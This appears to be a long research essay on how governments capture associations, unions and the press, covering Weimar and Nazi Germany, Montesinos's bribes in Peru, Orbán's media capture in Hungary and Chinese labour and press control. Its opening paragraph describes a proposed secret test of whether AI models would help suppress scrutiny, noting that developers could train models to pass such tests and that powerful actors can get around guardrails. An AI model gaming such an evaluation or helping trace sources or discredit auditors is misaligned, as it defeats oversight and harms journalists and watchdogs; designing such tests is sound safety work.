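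There is still no good test of whether models would help an employer or government to suppress scrutiny. A good test would include requests to trace a reporter's source or discredit an auditor. It would split the work into many innocent-looking tasks, and some requests would appear to come from the developer. Hall argues that the scenarios would also have to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train a model to pass. In a later Free Systems post, he reports that Anthropic has adopted his test, and he wants Google, OpenAI and others to do the same. But he considers any such test fundamentally limited, because the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

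## Germany, 1919 to 1935: associations before and after the Nazi takeover

Germany became a republic after its defeat in 1918 and a dictatorship in 1933. Researchers can use its records to ask separately whether weak associations helped the Nazis take power and whether the Nazis destroyed associations to keep it. Arendt and Kornhauser thought people with few attachments were the easiest to recruit. The journalist William Shirer, in his popular history of the Third Reich, described the party's core members as marginal loners.

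### Clubs and party membership before 1933

In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017) checked this picture against the number of clubs in 229 German towns and cities. They used city directories from the 1920s, which listed useful contacts such as doctors, bank branches and choirs. Leaving out political and religious groups, they counted 22,127 associations. Sports clubs, gymnasts, choirs and animal breeders made up more than 45% of these, and military associations another 13.5%.

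To measure how fast the party grew, they took a random sample of its membership cards and found 9,169 people who had joined in those towns between January 1925 and January 1933. They excluded later recruits because many people joined out of opportunism once Hitler was in government. Scaling up from the sample gives about 35 joiners per thousand inhabitants in the half of the towns with more clubs per head, and about 28 in the other half.

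That comparison could mislead, because Catholics and industrial workers formed fewer of the clubs in the directories and also had reasons to distrust the Nazis. When Satyanath and colleagues adjusted for religion, workforce and town size, the link became slightly stronger. Towns with twice as many clubs had about 16% more recruits, or about 300 more in an average city where 2,000 people joined. When they compared only towns in the same federal state, the link was about half as strong and only marginally statistically significant.

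The history of German clubs also makes it much less likely that a local tradition of nationalist extremism led people both to found clubs and to join the Nazis. Most German states restricted clubs until the revolution of 1848, and places where clubs took root early still had more of them in the 1920s. Many of the early clubs were liberal. Where records survive, towns that sent delegates to the democratic congresses of 1848 had a livelier club life in the 1920s. Towns with many gymnasts and choral singers in the 1860s also saw faster Nazi growth sixty years later. However, these towns may have differed from others in ways that nobody measured.

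The effect on votes was modest. Having one standard deviation more clubs (roughly a typical town's distance from the average) was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.9 percentage points higher in 1928, when the party averaged 3.4% in these towns, and 1.4 points higher in March 1933, when it averaged 40%. Clubs seem to have helped the party spread when it was tiny, but they explain little of its later vote.

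### How the party used the clubs

Berman (1997), in *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic*, had already offered an explanation, based on historians' studies of particular towns and organisations. Germans founded a great many clubs. The parties that middle-class Protestants voted for had weak local branches and seemed to serve big business and landowners. After the inflation of 1922–23, many of these voters gave up on the parties and put their energy into clubs, which they saw as a way to serve the public without political squabbling.

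By 1926 the Nazi Party was short of money and couldn't fill its meeting halls. It turned from city workers to the middle classes and farmers, and looked for people who already belonged to several clubs. These people knew how to organise and could tell the party what worried their neighbours. In the university town of Marburg, which the historian Rudy Koshar studied, about one voluntary group in four had at least one Nazi member by January 1933.

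One of them was Emil Wissner, a salesman who belonged to two gymnastics clubs and an association of white-collar employees. He joined the Nazi party in 1929 and recruited many people from these groups. Another recruit recalled that he had thought of the Nazis as criminals until he learned that a quiet colleague he respected was one of their local leaders. A stranger's speech would probably not have changed his mind.

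Consistent with this account, Satyanath and colleagues found that existing party members attracted new ones faster in towns with more clubs. From 1925 to 1928, membership grew about 50% faster in towns with one standard deviation more clubs. From 1929 to 1932, it grew only about 10% faster, presumably because by then most people could meet a Nazi without joining a club.

The party also captured whole organisations. The Reichslandbund, a farmers' league, had 5.6 million members by the end of the 1920s. In November 1930 the party's agricultural office, under Walther Darré, told its followers to get into every rural organisation, down to the riding clubs. In the league they took junior posts first and then went after the leadership. By 1932 one of the league's four presidents was a Nazi, and the league endorsed the party in that year's elections. The Nazis didn't yet control the national government,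 so they couldn't rely on the law or the police and instead took advantage of the fact that anyone could join.

### What defenders of the theory can answer

The findings are evidence against the simple version of the theory, in which any association protects a democracy. A defender can reply that the study mostly counted the wrong associations. A rabbit breeders' club can't call a strike or question a minister, so a town may have hundreds of clubs and very little that checks power. Workers' and Catholic clubs were closer to what Kornhauser wanted, since they had ties to large parties that could take members' demands to parliament. Berman notes that workers and Catholics were less likely to vote Nazi, and largely credits those ties. Satyanath and colleagues found that workers' clubs had a weaker link to Nazi recruitment than other clubs did, but the difference was too uncertain to be strong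 evidence.

Another reply, made by Berman (2021) in *Uncivil Civil Society*, is that clubs strengthen a democracy when they connect divided groups and weaken it when they deepen the divisions. In Germany, socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants each had their own choirs and bird-watching clubs, so someone with a busy social life could still have no friends outside his own group. On Berman's argument, clubs open to everyone should have slowed Nazi recruitment. Satyanath and colleagues found that open clubs, such as chess clubs, predicted faster recruitment, as exclusive gentlemen's clubs did, with only weak evidence that the exclusive ones were worse. A defender of the argument could still object that they classified clubs by type and not by who attended, since a chess club that anyone could join may have drawn all its players from one group.

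The most persuasive reply is that clubs do harm only where political institutions are failing. Satyanath and colleagues ranked the German states by how long the same government or party had stayed in office and how much of the time at least one main pro-republican party was in power. They analysed Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns.

| Towns | Number of towns | Change in recruitment with one standard deviation more clubs |
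|---|---|---|
| Unstable states outside Prussia | 58 | +0.44 standard deviations |
| Prussia | 119 | +0.14 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Stable states outside Prussia | 48 | −0.02 (not clearly different from zero) |

This supports Berman's view that clubs become useful to extremists when their members have lost faith in government. But the groups of towns are small, and stable states may have differed in other ways. Prussia, which Otto Braun led for almost the whole period, also cracked down on Nazi paramilitaries and stopped Hitler from speaking there for long stretches, so its police may have mattered more than its stability. The effect of clubs in the stable states was about zero, so clubs did not clearly protect those states.

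It is possible, as a defender of Arendt might argue, that a man could belong to six clubs and still be lonely in her sense, but then no membership count could be evidence against her. The wider evidence is mixed. Some historians blame the decay of club life after 1930 for Nazi success in the Black Forest, and studies of Italian fascism disagree about whether associations helped or hindered it. For Germany as a whole, a shortage of associations does not seem to have brought the Nazis to power. Strong unions and parties might have kept them from power if the economy had not collapsed.

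### Unions, newspapers and clubs after January 1933

In March 1920 a general strike called by German unions helped to bring down the Kapp Putsch, an attempted coup by right-wing officers and politicians, within five days. Union leaders did not call another general strike in July 1932, when the national government removed Braun's government in Prussia by decree, or when Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. The unions still had offices, money and millions of members, but by then more than five million people were out of work, and employers could easily replace anyone who went on strike.

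The unions lost their legal protection on 28 February 1933, the day after a fire at the Reichstag, when an emergency decree suspended the constitutional rights to free speech, a free press, assembly and association. The leaders of the main union federation tried to save it by distancing themselves from the Social Democrats and urging their members to attend the government's May Day celebrations. On 2 May, stormtroopers and SS men occupied union offices across the country, arrested the leaders and seized the funds. On 10 May the party founded the German Labour Front to replace the unions. A law of 19 May gave state-appointed trustees the power to set wages, so the Labour Front had nothing to bargain over, and it did not organise strikes.

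The government closed the Communist and Social Democratic newspapers in the first months of 1933 but let most of the others continue. It controlled these largely through the people who wrote them. The Editors' Law of 4 October 1933, which took effect in January 1934, required every editor to be on an official register. It excluded most Jews and people married to Jews, and required editors to keep out anything that might weaken the Reich. Publishers could keep their property, and readers still received papers with the same names, but an editor who defied the government could be removed from the register, and then no other newspaper could employ him.

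Workers' sports and singing clubs mostly disappeared in 1933. Other clubs could usually carry on if they accepted Nazi leaders and expelled their Jewish members. Even organisations that had helped the Nazis lost their independence. Satyanath and colleagues report that one early party member had called the Wandervogel, a youth hiking movement, his "personal preparatory school for National Socialism", but the Nazis still outlawed it. In September 1933 Darré, by then minister of agriculture, set up the Reich Food Estate, a compulsory body that replaced the farmers' league which had endorsed Hitler.

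The Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' organisation with at least half a million members at its peak, is an even clearer case. Berman thinks it did much to draw voters away from the moderate parties. Hitler moved its younger men into the stormtroopers and dissolved what was left in November 1935. A government that wanted only to silence its opponents would have had little reason to do this, so the case is good evidence that such regimes destroy associations because they are independent, whatever their politics.

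The churches kept more of their independence than most other organisations. In July 1933 the Catholic Church signed a treaty with the government meant to protect its religious associations, but the government soon began to break it. A minority of Protestant clergy organised the Confessing Church in 1934 to resist Nazi control of their church. Both churches had parishes, loyal members and an authority that did not come from the state, which made them harder to replace than a sports federation. But they mostly defended their own affairs and did not act as a general check on the government.

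### Northeim

*The Nazi Seizure of Power* (Allen 1984, revised from the 1965 edition) traces the takeover in Northeim, a railway town of about 10,000 people in Lower Saxony. Allen read the local newspapers and archives and interviewed people who had lived through it. In *All Politics is Local*, Bergerson (2008) stresses Allen's finding that the takeover was mostly the work of local people. The town's Nazis had to pay for their own speakers, so they soon learned which subjects drew large audiences. They also marched, petitioned and picked fights. Middle-class residents disliked the violence but were more afraid of the Marxists, and by 1932 almost two-thirds of the town's voters supported the party.

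After the Reichstag fire, local Nazis searched for hidden weapons, purged their opponents and took over the town's institutions. According to a set of school slides, *how the nazis took control of northeim*, these included sports clubs, choirs, unions, the Red Cross and the library, and the choirs had to elect a Nazi leader. The slides cite no evidence, but the list fits what happened elsewhere. Fletcher (2002), reviewing Allen's book, calls the result atomisation, in which terror and rumour destroyed trust, cut people off from their normal social life and left them powerless to act. By 1935, people in the town routinely took part in the rituals, and officials asked little more of them.

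Bergerson thinks Allen sometimes believed his informants too readily. They told him that nobody had understood what Nazism would mean, although they had watched it on their own streets for years. Their memories of isolation are open to the same doubt, because saying that nobody could be trusted also gave them a reason for having done nothing. Ordinary residents had helped to create the fear by denouncing one another. Northeim was also unusual because the Nazis won a majority there before 1933, as they did in few other towns. Its clubs probably had more members who welcomed the change than clubs elsewhere did.

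Northeim also makes it harder to say why the Nazis interfered with choirs. Bergerson attributes much of the momentum to conviction and to rivalry between local party bosses, so a choir may have lost its chairman because a party member wanted the job. The raids on the unions, the Editors' Law and the end of the Stahlhelm are better evidence of what the leadership intended. Although dense club life had not stopped the Nazis from taking power, they still treated independent organisations as a danger afterwards. Part of the reason may be that they had built their own party inside other people's clubs.

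## Peru and Hungary: what it costs a government to capture the press

The Nazi government could close a newspaper or strike its editor off the register. A government that still has to win elections, and wants people to believe that the press is free, usually has to win over the owners instead, which costs money. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) presents an economic model of that cost. Peru in the 1990s and Hungary after 2010 left unusually detailed records to compare with the model.

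### A model of the price

In the model, an incumbent politician is either good or bad for voters, who can't know which before the next election unless the press tells them. There are *n* identical news outlets. If the incumbent is bad, they may find proof, which they can publish or suppress, but they can't make up a story. Because audiences want news, an outlet that publishes the proof alone earns *a*, and outlets that publish together divide *a* equally. Re-election is worth *r* in total to the incumbent. Before the outlets publish, she can secretly offer each one something to keep quiet.

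An outlet usually receives less than the incumbent spends. A cash bribe carries a risk of prosecution, for example, and a policy that helps an owner's other business may cost the country far more than the owner gains. Besley and Prat call this gap a transaction cost, t, which is the amount the incumbent has to spend for each unit of benefit that reaches the outlet.

It might seem enough to make up each outlet's lost revenue, a/n. But in the model one published story informs every voter, so the incumbent gains nothing unless she silences all the outlets, and they know it. An outlet that receives an offer can infer that the rest will stay quiet, and that it would have the whole audience if it refused. It will take no less than a, so each outlet costs her t × a. She can profitably buy the press only if the total is no more than office is worth to her:

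**n × t × a ≤ r**

Suppose staying in office is worth 13 to the incumbent and the story is worth 1 to an outlet that has it alone. Suppose also that the transaction cost is 2, meaning she spends 2 for every 1 an outlet receives. Each outlet then costs her 2. Six outlets cost 12, so she buys them all and is still 1 better off. Seven would cost 14, so she buys none and all seven publish. If she had only needed to replace lost revenue, six outlets sharing one audience would have cost her 2 in total. She pays the other 10 because any one of them could break the story alone.

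If a merger reduced the seven outlets to six, she could afford to buy the whole press. She could also buy more outlets if audience revenue fell, and if a story were worth only 0.5, she could buy thirteen. A lower transaction cost also makes capture cheaper, and Besley and Prat expect that cost to depend on who owns the press. They think state-owned outlets are the cheapest to influence, unless they are well protected, as the BBC is, and outlets with many small shareholders are the most expensive. A government can easily reward an owner who has other businesses. The Fiat group, for example, controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers until 2003, and it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports and from new roads.

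The more office is worth to a ruler (a larger r), the more outlets he can also afford to pay for their silence. If advanced AI let him live on the profits of AI companies, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, office would be worth more to him. Adding newspapers would then help only if their number grew faster than the value of office.

Besley and Prat also consider a government that rewards outlets with access, such as an exclusive interview with the prime minister. This keeps them quiet only if an interview that every other outlet also gets is still worth more than being first to report the scandal. Capture is again harder when there are many outlets, because an interview loses value as more of them get one. In another extension, politicians can steal less when they expect reporters to catch them. A country with few published scandals may therefore have either a very independent press or a very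 obedient one, so counting scandals is a poor way to measure press freedom.

In Besley and Prat's data from 88 countries, heads of government had held office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the leading newspapers, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat call the comparison crude and don't claim that it shows cause. The causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who stays in office longer has more time to acquire newspapers.

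### Peru: receipts and videotapes

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990. Two years later he closed Congress and suspended the constitution. Elections resumed, but Peru became a competitive authoritarian regime. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept it running by bribing politicians, judges and media owners. Montesinos asked for receipts and filmed many of the meetings, because proof of the bribes gave him leverage over the people who took them. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to work out how much he paid to undermine each check on the government's power between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term.

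| Who received the money | Monthly total | How many Montesinos needed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | Under $300,000 | Ten of 69 opposition members for a majority | Signed agreements, receipts and testimony |
| Judges | About $250,000 | Three of five on the Supreme Court, plus friendly judges for sensitive cases | Receipts for about $100,000; the rest is a guess |
| Television owners | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel | Contracts, videos and press reports |

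The television total is approximate too. McMillan and Zoido put Channel 5's payments at about $500,000 a month but elsewhere list a contract for $9 million. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, received $1.5 million a month. According to Montesinos's bookkeeper, the intelligence service was taking in $8 million to $9 million a month by 2000, so the payments to television would have taken about a third of that.

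The contract with Channel 2 shows most clearly what Montesinos was buying. It ran from 6 November 1999 to 9 April 2000, the day of the first round of the presidential election, and paid $500,000 a month in advance. Every day, the channel had to clear its headlines and news programmes with Montesinos, "the Contractor". It could not interview a candidate without his written approval, and he could keep any journalist off the air. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week. He also agreed "to do whatever else is necessary". No court could have enforced the contract, and Montesinos kept the only copy. Paying by the month gave the owners a reason to keep obeying him.

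Some tabloids had set prices. *El Tío* charged Montesinos $500 for a short article, $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $5,000 for a full page. The cash totals understate what he paid, because they leave out payments that looked more like ordinary business. The state became Peru's largest advertiser, and its advertising spending rose by 52% between 1997 and 1999. Media companies could pay off tax debts by running free advertisements for the government health agency. Montesinos also got a bank to refinance about $13 million that Channels 2 and 4 owed, and settled a tax problem for the banker in return.

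Channel 2's case also showed other owners what could happen if they refused to cooperate. Its majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, was a naturalised Peruvian of Israeli origin. In 1997 the channel reported that intelligence agents had been tortured for talking to the press, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary. The interior ministry stripped Ivcher of his citizenship, so he could not legally own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders friendly to the government. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier.

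The seizure also caused problems for the government. It led to protests in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after the court heard the case. The new owners of Channel 2 still collected half a million dollars a month. This fits Besley and Prat's reasoning, because although Montesinos had helped them take over the channel, he still needed their silence and they could charge for it.

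### The channel he left alone

The newspapers *El Comercio* and *La República* and the magazine *Caretas*, which Montesinos had not bought off, kept criticising the government despite libel suits, arbitrary detention and death threats. Tabloids in his pay called independent reporters terrorists and "rabid animals". *El Comercio* was financially sound, and one family had controlled it since 1898. The newspaper also owned Channel N, a small cable news channel whose monthly fee most Peruvians could not afford.

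In one recording Montesinos dismisses *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, and says he is worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people. In the basic model, ignoring the newspaper would be a serious mistake, because any outlet that publishes informs everyone. In Peru the independent papers had mostly educated and well-off readers, and for several years their stories did little to weaken him. He may not have been able to buy *El Comercio* anyway, since McMillan and Zoido suggest that its owners valued their reputation too highly to sell.

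On 14 September 2000, less than four months after Fujimori's re-election, the congressman Fernando Olivera played a videotape at a press conference. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Nobody has established how the tape left Montesinos's office. Channel N showed it repeatedly. Montesinos warned the other television owners that they would fall with him, but their channels began to broadcast the tape too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Venezuelan police later arrested Montesinos.

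The collapse may have been so fast because each owner's silence was valuable to the government only while the other owners also stayed silent. Once enough people had seen or heard about the tape, a channel that ignored it lost viewers and no longer protected anyone. McMillan and Zoido offer a similar guess about why the owners broke their silence. They also point out that many people already suspected the government of corruption before the tape, and that once it was on television, everyone knew that everyone else had seen it too.

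Montesinos did all this without AI, which took a great deal of labour. His staff transcribed the television news around the clock and gave him a daily summary of how much airtime had been for him and how much against. His office had 25 screens showing hidden-camera pictures from places such as Congress and the courts. The network involved more than 1,400 people. Current AI systems could do the transcribing and scoring for very little money, with far fewer clerks who could steal a tape. A government would still have to pay an owner as much for his silence, but checking that he was keeping to the deal would be much cheaper.

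### Whether the highest price marks the strongest check

Montesinos paid a channel owner about a hundred times as much as a politician or a judge, and McMillan and Zoido conclude from this that television was the strongest check on the government. One objection is that the owners were richer, so they would have needed larger bribes anyway. A judge might sell a ruling for two or three times his salary, while a few thousand dollars would hardly interest the owner of a television station. McMillan and Zoido reply that many channels were deep in debt, which reportedly made their owners easier to buy. This only weakens the objection, because a businessman who owes millions still needs a larger payment than a judge does.

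McMillan and Zoido's estimate that judges cost $250,000 a month relies on assumptions, because the judicial records have gaps. They assumed that 11 Supreme Court judges with no recorded payments received about as much as their colleagues, and that 15 lower judges received $3,000 a month each. They also had to guess that the receipts were for monthly payments. But even if the true figure were four times as high, judges would have cost $1 million a month, still much less than television.

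A price shows only the least that something was worth to the buyer. If Montesinos paid $3 million a month for television, its silence was worth at least that much to him. He paid less than $300,000 for Congress, but he might have paid ten times as much if he had needed to. The price was low because he had 69 possible sellers and needed only ten. He bought twelve members who changed party and five more who stayed in their parties as informants, so no single member could threaten to bring down the majority.

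McMillan and Zoido use this point about bargaining to help explain why television cost so much. The price gap therefore partly reflects how easily Montesinos could replace one seller with another. Another reason judges were cheap is that Fujimori had already weakened them. His reforms had put 73% of the judiciary on provisional appointments by 1997, and the government could dismiss provisional judges. The bribery receipts don't include any political damage he suffered for this.

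They have a better argument for the importance of television, which is that voters can punish a government for corrupting judges or legislators only if they hear about it. On their account, control of the media was valuable to Montesinos by itself and more valuable if he also controlled the judges, but control of the judges was worth nothing to him without control of the media.

The last part looks too strong. A captured judge took Channel 2 away from Ivcher, so control of the courts helped Montesinos gain control of television. The evidence supports only the conclusion that television was the most expensive check to silence and was very dangerous to the government once it was no longer silenced. It doesn't show that the courts and Congress were weak checks before Fujimori began to undermine them.

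Peru is also unusual because the buyer kept such good records, including tapes, and then fell from power. Economists would have much less evidence about a government that bought its press just as thoroughly but kept control of its records.

### Hungary: friendly owners and state advertising

After Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010, his government influenced the press mostly through legal means. Its new media law alarmed the European Union. The Hungarian news site 444's *The Art of Media War* (2022) describes the most outrageous clauses, such as the power to impose very large fines on newsrooms, as bait. The government agreed to change them but kept the parts that later proved more useful. It could then use radio frequencies, state advertising and broadcasting rules to help its friends.

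The most important friend was Lajos Simicska, Orbán's former college roommate, whose business group owned the conservative daily *Magyar Nemzet* and bought several billboard companies in 2009. The working paper *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) tests whether the government was rewarding his companies and whether they gave anything in return. It compares monthly advertising data from 1994 to 2016 for 200 state-owned firms, such as the national lottery, and the 500 largest private advertisers. If both groups moved their money to a newspaper, it had probably become a better place to advertise, but if only the state-owned firms did, politics was the likelier reason.

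| What happened | Share measured | State-owned firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right won the 2010 election | *Magyar Nemzet*'s share of advertising in the main left-wing and right-wing dailies | Rose from 43% to a peak of 91% | Roughly followed circulation |
| The right won the 2010 election | Simicska's share of billboard advertising | Rose from 30% to over 80% | Stayed below 30% |
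| Simicska's business partner bought the free newspaper *Metropol* in 2011 | *Metropol*'s share of newspaper advertising | Rose from 20% to 50% in a month | Hardly changed |
| Simicska and Orbán fell out in February 2015 | The combined share of *Magyar Nemzet* and *Metropol* | Fell from 60% to 20% | Did not change |

A government's wish to reach different people from its predecessor wouldn't explain its advertising in *Metropol*, a tabloid that people picked up in underground stations, because the paper's readers can't have changed much in a month. A sincere wish by Orbán's government to support conservative journalism would explain the money for *Magyar Nemzet*, but not the money for billboards, which carry no journalism. Szeidl and Szucs also think it unlikely that friendly companies were giving the government cheap advertising, because the average annual profit of *Magyar Nemzet*'s publisher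 roughly tripled after 2010.

To see what the government got in return for its advertising, the researchers listed corruption scandals and searched each outlet's website for articles about them. *Magyar Nemzet* rarely covered these scandals while the advertising lasted. After Simicska fell out with Orbán, it gave them about 70% more space than did a smaller right-wing daily that Simicska had never owned. The numbers are low, since the smaller daily mentioned the scandals in only about 1.3% of its articles. But coverage in the main left-wing daily, which had no part in the quarrel, changed very little relative to coverage in the smaller right-wing daily.

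The billboards also benefited Orbán's party, Fidesz. In the elections of 1998 to 2006, before Simicska bought the billboard companies, political parties placed about the same share of their billboard advertising with them as private firms did. In 2010 and 2014, Fidesz's share was about 31 percentage points higher than that of private firms, and other parties' share was about 22 points lower. Szeidl and Szucs conclude that the companies favoured Fidesz and rationed space to everyone else.

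It is harder to say whether money alone changed the news. Simicska was angry enough to insult Orbán in public on the day they fell out, and he might have printed more about corruption even if he had kept the advertising. The news site Origo provides a cleaner test because its owner, the Hungarian subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, stayed the same while its coverage changed. In 2014 Origo's editor lost his job after the site had investigated a government scandal, allegedly because of government pressure. Compared with its main rival, Index, Origo then published less about corruption (about half a percentage point of all articles), and state-owned firms shifted their advertising towards it by 17 to 21 percentage points more than private firms did.

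After a business group with ties to the governor of the central bank bought Origo in 2016, both changes became much larger. Advertising by state-owned firms, relative to private firms, was now 49 to 61 points above its starting level, and the gap in corruption coverage had widened by 1.65 points. This fits capture, but a new owner could also change coverage by appointing new editors, whether or not the state rewards it.

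Szeidl and Szucs also estimate Besley and Prat's transaction cost at about 1.9, meaning that the government spent $1.90 to give a connected outlet a dollar's worth of advertising. This is close to the 2 in the worked example. Badly placed advertising wasted between 9% and 33% of what the state-owned firms spent.

Even so, the price may have restrained Orbán less than it restrains the politician in the model, who stops buying outlets when their total price exceeds what office is worth to her. When the lottery or an electricity company buys the advertisements, its customers and the taxpayer pay most of the cost, so a government can afford many more outlets than its leaders could pay for themselves. Public money therefore weakens the protection that a large number of newspapers should provide.

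### From one friend to many, and then to a foundation

Simicska had become a danger to Orbán because he controlled so much of the pro-government press. After 2015 the government's supporters divided that press among several owners who had no close business ties to each other. Mértek Media Monitor's *Soft Censorship Hungary 2015* argues that Orbán was deliberately ensuring that no owner had enough resources to become an independent power. Newman, of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reports that TV2, one of the two largest commercial channels, went to the government's film commissioner.

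State advertising then went to the new owners' outlets. According to the Irish Times editorial *The indications of a bought Press in Hungary*, TV2 received nearly a fifth of all state advertising in one year, four times as much as its nearest rival. *Magyar Nemzet*'s share fell by more than 80% in two years, and the paper closed in April 2018, days after Orbán won another election. A pro-government daily later took its name.

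In November 2018 most of the friendly owners donated their outlets, more than 400 newspapers, websites and broadcasters, to a new body called the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA, from its Hungarian initials). The government declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which prevented the competition authority from examining it. In the model, silencing this many outlets should be very expensive if each can decide for itself, but putting them under a single foundation removes that difficulty. The foundation also has no owner who might quarrel with the prime minister and take two newspapers with him, as Simicska did.

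Hungarian newspapers could still publish legally throughout this period, and very few journalists went to prison. The government mainly cut off outlets' income, and it could also use licensing to put pressure on broadcasters. It kept many outlets open under owners who agreed with the government.

### Who held out, and the election of April 2026

Some of the Hungarian press escaped capture. RTL, the other large commercial channel, had a foreign parent company, the kind of owner Besley and Prat expect to be less beholden to a government. When the owners of Index dismissed its editor in July 2020, more than seventy of its staff resigned, and many of them started a new site, Telex. The staff could still refuse to work for Index's owners, and enough readers were willing to fund the new site.

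Online publishing also made it cheaper to start again. Tech Policy Press describes the internet as the main refuge for journalists in countries with captured media, and reports that advertising through platforms such as Google Ads helped investigative outlets in Hungary, Turkey and Serbia stay open. Orbán could not control this income, but it made the outlets partly dependent on the decisions of foreign technology companies.

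In February 2024, 444 revealed that President Katalin Novák, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. She resigned eight days later. Péter Magyar, until then a little-known Fidesz insider, broke with the party and attacked it in an interview on Partizán, an independent YouTube channel. The interview made him famous without help from government-controlled broadcasters. As in Peru, outlets that had looked too small to matter badly damaged the government once they had a strong enough story.

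Magyar's party, Tisza, won the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026. The win ended Orbán's sixteen years in power, according to *Elections in Hungary* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW. Tisza took 53.18% of the vote and 141 of 199 seats in the final count, as reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Fidesz and its ally had about 38% with nearly all votes counted. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) put turnout at a record 79.5% on preliminary figures, and notes that Tisza had never contested a national parliamentary election before.

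The result is strong evidence that a government can lose even with most of the press on its side. In Besley and Prat's basic model, capture reduces the turnover of politicians to zero, because voters have no other way to judge the incumbent before they vote. Hungarians could also judge their government by prices. Annual inflation had passed 25% in early 2023, and people who bought food could see that whatever was in the newspapers. Guriev and Treisman's account of information autocrats fits Hungary better, since in it the public can judge a ruler by living standards as well as by the news.

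Capturing the media may have helped Orbán even though he lost in 2026. He won in 2014, 2018 and 2022 while his allies' share of the media was growing, and nobody can say how those elections would have gone with a freer press. Nor can anyone tell from his defeat how many votes friendly media still brought him in 2026. The electoral system also exaggerates his loss. It favors the largest party, so Tisza won 71% of the seats with 53% of the vote. A more divided opposition might well have lost under the same rules.

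Tisza now has enough seats to change the constitution as well as the media law, and being in government gives it control of the state-owned firms' advertising budgets. Szeidl and Szucs found that under left-wing governments before 2010, these firms divided their advertising between the two main dailies much as private companies did. So a new government can choose to stop paying for friendly coverage, but the next one could start again. Szeidl and Szucs expected regulating government advertising to reduce capture significantly, and such a law would be harder to reverse than a minister's decision not to buy coverage.

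## China: facial recognition, censorship and collective action

Orbán had to keep winning elections, and in April 2026 he lost one, a risk the Chinese Communist Party doesn't face. The party owns or licenses the country's newspapers, and the law permits only one union federation. But Chinese people still strike, protest and complain online in very large numbers, so the party works hard to stop them from joining together. Researchers have measured two of its tools, facial recognition and the deletion of posts. The party controlled unions and newspapers decades before it had either tool.

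### One union federation

Every lawful union in China belongs to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the party leads and which claims about 300 million members. Workers who want a branch at their factory need approval from the next level up in the federation, and managers often run the branches. China dropped the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. In Linz's terms, this pattern is totalitarian because the party absorbs the unions instead of tolerating a few independent ones.

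Chinese workers do strike, usually without the official union federation. In 2010, workers at a Honda parts factory in Foshan won a large pay rise after a strike in which local union officials scuffled with them. Small labour groups in the same province, Guangdong, often used foreign money to teach workers how to choose representatives and bargain. In December 2015, police detained staff from several of these groups. A law that took effect in 2017 also threatened the groups' income by putting foreign funds under police supervision.

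In 2018 workers at Jasic Technology, which makes welding equipment in Shenzhen, objected to fines and to underpaid contributions to their housing fund. They asked the federation's district office how to set up a union branch, and dozens of colleagues signed up. The company then formed a union without them and dismissed the organisers, and the district office called the workers' effort illegal. On 27 July police detained about thirty workers and supporters. Students from Peking University and other leading universities came to help, and on 24 August police raided the flat where they were staying and detained about fifty people.

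Many of these students were Marxists who wanted the party to live up to its own doctrine. Their loyalty to it did not protect them, much as nationalism did not protect the Stahlhelm in Germany. AI played no known part in the outcome. The company fired people, the police arrested them and universities pressured the students who remained.

Strikes have continued since. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that tracked them through social media, recorded about 1,500 in 2024. It closed in June 2025, saying it had run out of money, so outsiders now know less about Chinese strikes. The strikes it recorded were mostly short and confined to one workplace, and the workers rarely had an organisation that could apply the lessons to the next dispute.

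### Newspapers with readers but no protection

Chinese newspapers gained some editorial freedom in the 1990s, when the party cut subsidies and many papers had to earn money from readers and advertisers. *Southern Weekly*, a Guangzhou paper, became known for exposing corruption. But a party body still owned it and could replace its editors. In January 2013 some of its journalists went on strike after provincial propaganda officials rewrote a New Year message that had called for constitutional government. They went back to work within days, and the paper became much more cautious.

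Readers' money helps the press less in China than it did in Hungary, because the state also controls who may report and how widely a story can spread. Journalists need a state-issued press card. Privately owned websites may republish political news from approved outlets but may not report it themselves. The financial magazine *Caixin*, which has many paying subscribers, published some of the best reporting from Wuhan in early 2020. In October 2021 the internet regulator left it off the list of outlets that other websites may republish.

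Investigative reporting survives where the central government finds it useful. In July 2024 *The Beijing News*, a paper owned by the city's party committee, reported that tankers were carrying fuel and then cooking oil without being cleaned in between. The central government ordered an investigation.

In June 2024 a Guangzhou court sentenced Huang Xueqin, a freelance investigative journalist, to five years in prison for inciting subversion, and the labour activist Wang Jianbing to three and a half. According to their supporters, the prosecution relied heavily on regular gatherings at Wang's flat, where activists talked about their work. Weekly meetings between a reporter and a labour organiser could grow into an association, even if nobody there plans a protest.

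### Facial recognition and unrest

People without a union or a newspaper can still gather in the street, but facial recognition helps the police identify them. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads Chinese officials to buy facial recognition technology, and whether the technology then reduces unrest.

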